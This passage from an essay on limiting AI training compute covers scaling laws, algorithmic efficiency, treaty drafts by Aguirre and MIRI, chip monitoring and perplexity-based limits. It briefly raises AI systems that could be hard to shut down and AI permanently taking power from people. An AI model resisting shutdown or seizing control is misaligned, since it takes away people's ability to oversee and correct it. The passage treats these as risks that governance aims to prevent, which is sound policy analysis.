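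Some equipment needs a ship above a certain size. Two half-size carriers can't launch an aircraft that needs the full length of a large carrier's deck, and smaller warships can't carry a 16-inch gun turret if their hulls are too small for it. Replacing a large ship with ships below the required size therefore means losing the capability altogether. This is a good reason to build some large ships, but it doesn't make them harder to put out of action. Wills (2022) reports that better anti-ship missiles have led some people to question the US Navy's preference for fewer, larger ships.

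### From tons to FLOP

A limit on training compute would leave AI developers in much the same position as Zara's designers, with one input fixed and everything else open to improvement. They would have more reason than before to work on algorithms, data and the later stages of training.

AI developers working under a compute limit would probably have more room to improve than warship designers did. Armour plate of a given thickness has a fixed weight, so designers could add it only by giving up something else, and they exceeded the limit when they had nothing left to give up. Better algorithms can raise an AI system's capability without any such sacrifice. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability constant, whereas the naval powers raised theirs.

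A limit may also push work into a different kind of system. The treaty stopped navies from building the battleships they wanted, so they put more money into carriers. Hoffman notes that the US Navy's leaders ranked carriers last in their budget requests, yet carriers proved far more useful than battleships in the Second World War.

The comparison is weaker because the naval limits had a different purpose. The naval powers were limiting each other's fleets, so each cared mainly about its strength relative to the rest. The treaty could succeed even if every ship became more dangerous, as long as no navy got far ahead. It mentions accidents only to let a country replace a capital ship or carrier lost in one. A limit meant to contain accidents has to restrict the damage each unit can do, and it fails if even one unit is far too large.

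The salvo model also treats survival as a benefit, because a navy wants its own ships to keep fighting. If the units were the danger, their better odds of survival would be a reason not to split them up. Eight small ships are harder to put out of action than one large ship, and eight small AI systems working together could likewise be harder to shut down than one large system.

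## How capability grows with compute

A ceiling on training compute limits harm only if models trained with less compute can do less harm. For explosives, the exponent relating damage to size can be derived from physics, but nobody can derive an equivalent exponent for AI. The case for a ceiling therefore depends on measurements of how capability rises with compute and a judgement about how danger rises with capability.

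### What a scaling law predicts

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave probability q to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln q. Its overall loss is the average over a large sample of text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it one tenth has a loss of 2.30.

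A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the training run. The best known dates from 2022, when researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the run, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which exists because the model and its data are finite. The researchers estimated E at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. The formula is usually called Chinchilla, after a model they trained to test their findings.

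Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute is roughly 6ND. According to the formula, the best way to use ten times the compute is to train 2.8 times as many parameters on 3.5 times as much data. This multiplies the second term by 2.8^(−0.34) and the third by 3.5^(−0.28), both about 0.70, so the reducible loss falls by about 30%.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
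|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.22 | 1.91 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.16 | 1.85 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.11 | 1.80 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

### Why tasks improve unevenly

A smooth fall in loss doesn't guarantee smooth gains on tasks. One reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a particular skill may affect only a tiny share of the tokens. Another is that many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right independently, its chance of finishing depends on its reliability like this:

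| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An improvement from 80% to 90% would barely change the score on a test that counted only finished tasks. A further improvement from 90% to 99% would turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

Real tests can show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared training compute with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did little better than guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the format. Above that point, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Results from the smaller models alone would have given little reason to expect this rise.

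### The best score for a given budget

A regulator choosing a compute ceiling needs to know how capable the best models below it could be. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing test results and their own tests of more than 2,000 models. The models date from 2022 to 2026, and developers had released the weights of nearly all of them. Most had also undergone post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason.

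For each level of pre-training compute, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that 98% of models fall below. They avoided using the highest score itself because outliers are common. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of compute, which can only rise and eventually levels off. At 10^24 FLOP the curves give these attainable scores:

| Test | What it covers | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
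| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning problems | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of academic subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

The researchers tested whether the curves would last by dividing the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitting a curve to each period and checking it against the next. If a curve still held, about 2% of the newer models would score above it. The actual share was within two percentage points of that on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. Newer models beat the old curve more often in mathematics, and there was a smaller shift in following instructions. The researchers also ran their own tests on models dating up to March 2026. The best scores were still below the curves on most tasks, with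 mathematics again the main exception.

These results are fairly encouraging for a size limit. On four of the six tests, a limit on compute would also have roughly limited scores, at least for a while. But the curve leaves out the top 2% of models, which matter most to someone worried about the worst case. Zhang and colleagues also note that a new kind of training recipe could raise what models can achieve at every level of compute.

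Knowing a model's compute also helped less than one might expect. The share of newer models scoring above the line was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points with the S-shaped curve, compared with 3.6 with a flat line that ignored compute. Three underlying factors explained about 95% of the differences between models across the six tests, and only one of the three clearly rose with compute.

### Small models and distillation

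Small models have improved quickly, though more at some tasks than others. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach at the start and end of the period their data covers. In hard mathematics it rose from 3% to 94%, but on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. One likely reason is that models store facts in their weights, and a small model has fewer weights.

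Training a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute. Training 13 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and training them on 30 trillion takes thirty times as much. When Zhang and colleagues plotted mathematics scores against compute instead of parameters, the newer models had improved on older ones mainly at high levels of compute. Some of the progress in small models therefore probably came from longer training, which would count toward a limit on compute.

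Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, would be harder for such a limit to control. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, gives the example of a distilled version of the language model BERT. It kept 97% of the original's capabilities using about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute spent on the original.

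*The sample efficiency black hole* argues that better data has driven most recent progress and that rivals can easily copy this data by querying a public model and training on its answers. This would help explain why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

If larger models already exist when a limit takes effect, developers working under it could still learn from them. To prevent this, a regulator would have to withdraw those models, or at least stop developers from training on their outputs. This is less of a concern if nobody has yet trained a larger model. As Epoch AI points out, distilling from models trained with up to 10^25 FLOP makes their abilities cheaper to reproduce but doesn't provide the greater abilities that a larger run would bring.

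### Three ways danger could grow

None of these tests measures danger, which also depends on a model's reach and on who is using it. But the effect of a limit depends on how danger changes with compute, and three simple curves cover most of the possibilities. Here danger means the worst-case loss from one model, and the limit is 1/500 of the compute used in the largest training runs of the day (the frontier).

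If danger is proportional to compute, the damage exponent is 1, as it is for oil in a tank. The limit then cuts the worst-case loss by a factor of 500, and a regulator can set any level of risk by choosing the matching amount of compute.

If danger grows slowly with compute, the exponent is well below 1. If it is 0.15, about the rate at which the reducible loss shrinks in the Chinchilla formula, the same limit leaves about 40% of the original danger. Reducing the danger to a tenth would require a limit nearly five million times below the frontier. In this case, developers would lose little capability under a moderate limit, but the limit would add little safety.

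Danger could also stay low and then jump at some level of compute, for instance when a model becomes reliable enough to complete a long cyberattack alone. A limit would then prevent nearly all the danger if it were set below the jump, but almost none if it were set above. A regulator who doesn't know where the jump lies can only estimate the chance that a given limit is too high. If the jump is equally likely to fall in any of the five tenfold steps between 10^24 and 10^29 FLOP, that chance is 40% for a limit of 10^26 and 20% for a limit of 10^25.

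Test scores fit the slow shape best, since a tenfold increase in compute typically adds a modest number of points. But as the 20-step task shows, slow progress on each step can lead to a sudden change in what a model can finish, and serious attacks usually take many steps. We therefore can't rule out a jump from this evidence. The possibility of a jump is the strongest reason to have a limit, although regulators can't use it to decide where to set the limit.

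### Effective compute

All three shapes assume that a given amount of compute always produces the same capability, but better algorithms and data keep raising that capability. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If methods become three times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP has the same effective compute as a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old methods.

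How long a fixed limit lasts depends on how fast efficiency improves. If the limit is 500 times below the frontier and efficiency multiplies by g each year, models under the limit match the old frontier after t years, where

g^t = 500, or t = ln 500 / ln g.

When g is 3, a common estimate, t is about 5.7 years. After that time, models trained under the limit would be as capable as the largest ones were on the day it took effect. They would still be far behind the models that developers might have built without a limit, because developers have also been increasing compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that could continue for 5.7 years, it would multiply compute by about 9,000. The limit would slow progress a great deal, but it would not keep capability permanently below a chosen level.

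To do that, the regulator would have to divide the limit by three every year, and the limit would become difficult to enforce. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Anthropic trained its Mythos model with about 10^27 FLOP. A limit 500 times lower would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP. After five yearly cuts it would be about 8 × 10^21, which a single A100 running at its rated speed could perform in ten months. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips instead of large data centres.

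### How fast efficiency improves

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrived at about threefold a year, by tracking the cost of running open models at a given level of performance and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

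Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on one scale and found gains of about ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40, among the models with the best algorithms. In its February essay, Epoch AI gave a best guess of tenfold but considered anything from 2 to 50 plausible, partly because the data rarely include the compute developers use for post-training.

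*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, about sixtyfold a year. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, so it includes the benefit of distillation. A commenter on the post objected that a few inefficiently trained models had inflated the result. A reply cited several capability levels without those models, where the gains were still 16- to 26-fold a year.

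| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Time to offset a limit 500 times below the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues; *The Price of Progress* | about 3 | 5.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9 (3 to 40) | 2.8 years (1.7 to 5.7) |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 2.7 years (1.6 to 9) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 60 | 1.5 years |

Progress might be slower under a limit than any of these figures suggest, because some improvements help only in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older language models, called LSTMs, with the Transformers that replaced them. At about 10^15 FLOP, a tiny run, all the innovations it tested together made training about 8 times as efficient. For the largest runs of 2023, the estimated gain was about 3,360-fold, most of it from the switch to Transformers.

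If that is right, developers got much of their measured progress by using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and a ceiling on compute would stop that part of the progress. The evidence is limited, though. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the estimate for large runs extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also thinks that better data explains much of the recent progress, and data might keep improving under a ceiling.

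### When AI speeds up the research

All these estimates describe a period when people did nearly all the research. AI systems now do a growing share of it. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI said that people were still central to the work.

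The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR was confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

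*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica cautions that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

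Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began around April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

METR measured growth in test scores, not in compute efficiency. One can be roughly converted to the other if scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. For scores to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow as much in one year as it previously did in two, which is 225-fold. If training compute still grows only fivefold, efficiency has to grow 45-fold.

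At that rate, developers would offset the limit in about 1.6 years instead of 5.7. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast as before, efficiency would grow about ninefold a year and offsetting the limit would take about 2.8 years. Both estimates are crude because they are based on applying an average trend to one company and treating its test results as typical of everything its models can do.

They also describe a company with no limit on its training runs. Under a limit, researchers could keep using their existing large models as assistants but could not test new ideas at full scale. Even so, anyone designing a limit today should probably plan for it to last two or three years without adjustment, rather than six.

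### Whether compute is too poor a guide

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known criticism of using compute to govern AI in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changed too fast for any fixed threshold. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. Some risks that grow with scale, such as a model memorising private data, appear in models trained with far less compute than either threshold.

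Hooker's main evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Comparing parameters exaggerates the problem for a compute limit, because Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its training compute. Still, Llama's better performance with a fifth of the compute is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute determines capability.

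Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of thresholds, which are meant as a first filter and can therefore be crude. If a large model turns out to be harmless, the regulator can lift the extra requirements on it. Heim and Koessler also doubt that developers could evade a threshold simply by using less compute, because a model trained with the same methods but less compute would generally be weaker.

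This reply defends a size limit less well, because a limit is not a first filter. But some of Hooker's evidence also matters less for a limit. Falcon shows that a large model can be weak, and banning a weak model wastes an opportunity but does not cause a disaster. A limit fails when a model below it is dangerous. Hooker's better evidence that this can happen is the rapid improvement of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues later confirmed this improvement for mathematics and, to a lesser degree, for knowledge.

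Hooker recommends replacing fixed thresholds with ones that adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile threshold would work for choosing which models to inspect, but it would fail as a size limit because it would rise whenever developers trained larger models, when it would need to fall as algorithms improved.

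## Limits on the size of training runs

People who want a hard ceiling on training compute accept much of Hooker's criticism. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, would rather limit what models can do. But as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains, a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. The developer can, however, estimate the training compute before the run begins.

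### Early treaty drafts

An early draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would have required states to regulate AI systems above a "Danger Threshold" and prohibit those above a higher "Moratorium Threshold". The prohibition applied to both military and civilian systems. It extended to possession and use, so states would have had to give up any existing model above the higher threshold.

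Some later proposals called for oversight of large training runs instead of a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommended a treaty in which crossing a compute threshold would trigger strict oversight. Developers who crossed it would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management, overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes.

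### A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposed limiting training runs to 10^27 FLOP. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published the essay. No training run had been that large at the time. The limit was meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, while keeping existing models and somewhat larger ones legal. Aguirre also proposed limiting the inference rate and requiring companies to report every model above 10^25 FLOP.

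Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. He concedes that unless the compute ceiling is quite low, it probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. For such systems he relies mainly on licensing and liability. He proposes that a company whose AI is highly capable, general and autonomous should have to pay for any harm the AI causes, even if nobody can show that the company was at fault. One way for companies to avoid this strict liability would be to use at most a tenth of the compute the ceiling allows.

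Enforcement would begin in the United States, where the government would ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the limit and, within about a year, require them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. It would then negotiate with China and other countries that make advanced chips or host AI development. Their agreement would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency could lower the limit to offset better algorithms, or raise it if developers could guarantee that larger models were safe.

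If outsiders are right that Anthropic trained Mythos with about 10^27 FLOP, the largest models had reached the proposed ceiling by 2026. Adopting that ceiling now would prevent larger runs, but it would not reduce the worst loss that existing models could cause.

### A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, all at MIRI, set their ceiling a thousand times lower in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft has these rules:

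| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval, approved methods only, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, kept the same figures. A run of 10^24 FLOP cost about a million dollars in 2025, and several good models had already been trained with more compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model.

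MIRI did not think the frontier models of 2025 were dangerous in the way that concerned it. It set the ceiling below their training compute because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. It compared this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It also expected the agreement to take a year or two to come into force, and better algorithms would by then have made a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable.

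The lower level of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Models of that size had so far seemed harmless.

The United States and China would run the system through a council in which each has a veto. A technical body under the council would carry out the inspections. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show this body all its code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities, and it could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the ceiling. Its director could change the ceiling immediately for up to 30 days if delay would be a security risk.

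### Making a failure smaller or preventing it

Washington's limit on tankers was meant to keep each spill small enough for the state to recover from. Aguirre's ceiling and MIRI's are meant to stop anyone from building an AI that could permanently take power away from people. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the wars, cyberattacks or biological weapons that AI might make possible, but they don't think it could recover from even one such loss of power.

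The plan therefore assumes that danger jumps at some level of compute and that the ceiling is below the jump. MIRI calls this a gamble. A ceiling even slightly above the jump might fail completely.

On the other hand, such a ceiling depends less on AI systems failing independently. If no permitted model can do catastrophic harm, a fault shared by all copies of a model matters less, unless many weak systems could do such harm together. The ceiling would probably also make some ordinary accidents smaller, because weaker models can usually do less, but neither proposal includes an estimate of how much smaller.

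One precedent Scher and colleagues cite is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty was meant to hinder the development of more destructive warheads, not to make accidents at the test site smaller. Scher and colleagues' ceiling on training is similarly meant to hinder the development of more dangerous AI systems.

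### Counting compute across several models

Developers often build a new model from an old one. They may train the old model further, or train a new one on text generated by the old one. If the limit applied only to the latest run, a company could exceed it in stages.

Under the accounting rule in the appendixes to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, a model's total includes every computation that could have affected the finished model, including the computation used to prepare its data and to train any other model that supplied data. The count does not go back past the point where a person significantly changed the material.

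Suppose a company has a base model trained with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and builds three others from it. Leaving out the computation needed to write the training text, the rule gives these totals:

| New model | Its own run | Total that counts |
|---|---|---|
| The base model with further training | 1 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
| A small model trained on the base model's answers | 5 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^26 |
| A larger model trained on the base model's answers | 3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

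The last model would exceed the 10^27 limit, although its own training run used less than a third of that amount. Distillation would therefore not get around the limit as long as inspectors knew where the data came from.

The rule does not count discarded trial models, so a company could train ten models just under the ceiling, keep the best one and count only that run. Regulators would also have to decide how much a person must change a text before it no longer has to be traced.

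The MIRI draft treats any process that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as training. For models that predate the agreement, it allows only 10^23 FLOP of further training. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues set the limit on further training because they judged that governments could not stop people from using these models but could stop large modifications.

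Its definition of a training run doesn't include the compute used to train an older model that supplies data. A developer could therefore train a new model on a large old model's answers and count only the new run's compute. The inspectors would see the data and could refuse permission for runs above 10^22 FLOP, but nobody would check smaller runs.

A limit must also define its unit of measurement carefully. Chips can calculate with long, precise numbers or with shorter ones that are less precise but faster to process. The early treaty draft defined a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Under that rule, a developer can't lower the total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

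### Finding and monitoring the chips

Governments can't see a training run from outside, so they would have to track the chips. The MIRI draft uses the H100, a newer and faster Nvidia chip than the A100, as its unit of measurement. Any cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own a larger cluster.

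Running efficiently, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years, but 10^27 would take them two thousand years. The rule on clusters is therefore much stricter than it needs to be to prevent a repeat of the largest runs with current methods.

The extra margin allows for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues point out that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors watch must fall just as fast. It would go from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold efficiency improvement a year, this would take little more than a year.

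Each country would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters at declared sites and register the location, type and number of their chips, along with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, since an owner could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

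New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. The limit of 16 chips is therefore well below what governments could reliably detect, as MIRI admits.

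At declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference, because owners would still be allowed to run existing models. They could measure power, heat and network traffic, or repeat some of the declared work to check that it gave the same results. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training a large model requires very fast connections. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

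Keep the Future Human proposes that the chips do more of this work themselves. Each would contain a secret cryptographic key, which it would use to sign messages to a "governor", a company or agency with the power to authorise its use. This would make several controls possible:

- **Location.** Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a station within two milliseconds, it must be less than 300 kilometres away.
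- **Connections.** A chip could refuse to exchange data with any chip that is not on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster.
- **Metering.** A licence would cover a certain number of operations, after which the chip would stop until the governor renewed it.

Aguirre says that existing chips have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues are more cautious. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ideal versions that could withstand secret tampering by a capable state, although less secure ones might be ready within months. Until then, they would rely on inspectors with physical access.

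Developers might also spread one training run over many small clusters, each legal on its own. The MIRI draft counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are, much as the explosives rules treat magazines that stand too close together as one. Inspectors would still have to discover that the clusters were linked. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects this to become harder because companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for training over slow connections.

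Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit on permitted clusters, or asking internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for hidden runs. A lower size limit would mean more intrusive searches, and skilled adversaries might disguise their traffic.

Controlling the use of a finished model would be much harder than controlling training. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. A limit on training therefore has to be in place before anyone trains a dangerous model.

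### Research that needs little compute

Even if governments enforced a ceiling perfectly, researchers could find ways to get more from each FLOP. Whether the ceiling would slow them depends on how much compute their experiments need. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured this for 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

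For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used by the experiments in the paper that introduced it and the speed of the hardware they ran on. The experiments in the Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do that much computation in under an hour.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible compute. Some of these were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a full model to test them. Testing could still require a lot of hardware for a short time. One method for dividing a model among many chips took almost no FLOP to test but required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

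Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various limits. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have excluded only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. A limit of 10^24 FLOP for a single run is far looser than either.

These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything companies kept secret, so the research used more compute than they show. But the researchers had no strong reason to save compute, and under a limit they would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner. The study also covers only pre-training, although much recent progress has come from later stages of training.

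Compute limits may slow research more in future. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median compute needed will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware needed will be about 1,000 H100s. Limiting total research compute to that level could exclude many new ideas. Limiting each run to that level would exclude fewer, because researchers can divide their total compute among many small experiments.

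Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, though they say doing so is normally a bad idea. Their agreement would ban work that makes general AI more capable, and would limit training runs above 10^22 FLOP to methods on an approved list. They think governments could enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

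### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A ceiling on training doesn't stop companies from buying chips, and if they keep buying them, it becomes easier to break the agreement quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two countries that both stop developing more advanced AI, one six months behind the other. Either might resume in secret, so the agreement lasts only if each has time to respond to the other's cheating.

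In the model, installed compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. Research speed grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so it doubles every year. After two years, installed compute is 16 times as large, and a secret project can advance four times as fast as at the start.

If the lagging country cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because at first it makes about four fifths of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. After two years of growth in compute, it would need less than six months.

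As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them after about 19 months. Other assumptions change the date:

| Assumption | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
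| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It is never worthwhile |

Gan took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed others, so the exact months are unreliable. The mechanism is more convincing, because chips bought for permitted uses could also be used for a secret training run. The scenario includes a five-year pause, far longer than any of these agreements would last.

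Limiting the total number of chips would also help, because the time to respond would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. The MIRI draft would let the council do this by limiting how many AI chips the world makes each year. Training runs and chip stocks therefore need separate limits, just as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both the size of each battleship and the total tonnage of each country's battleships.

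### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing limits on a model's results instead of its compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that scaling laws predict.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for later models. Pachocki expects models to gain new transformative abilities between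 about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which abilities.

Business Standard reported that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should begin. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, the idea would build on an accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September, which Trump called "morally binding" but which has no legal force.

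A clear advantage of limiting perplexity instead of FLOP is that regulators would not have to keep tightening the limit to offset progress in pre-training. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same perplexity with a third of the compute, the limit still applies at the same point.

But companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70. The average loss is 0.70 if one company's software divides the passage into 100 tokens, and 0.56 if the other's divides it into 125. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that it was easy to adjust for this. One way would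 be to measure the loss per character.

Progress after pre-training is harder to limit. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Most of the progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5.2.

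A developer might also cheat by making a model worse at predicting unimportant text, which would raise its perplexity without much loss of useful ability. Zach Stein-Perlman, who raised this in a comment on the LessWrong post, prefers limits on compute.

### Proposals in Congress

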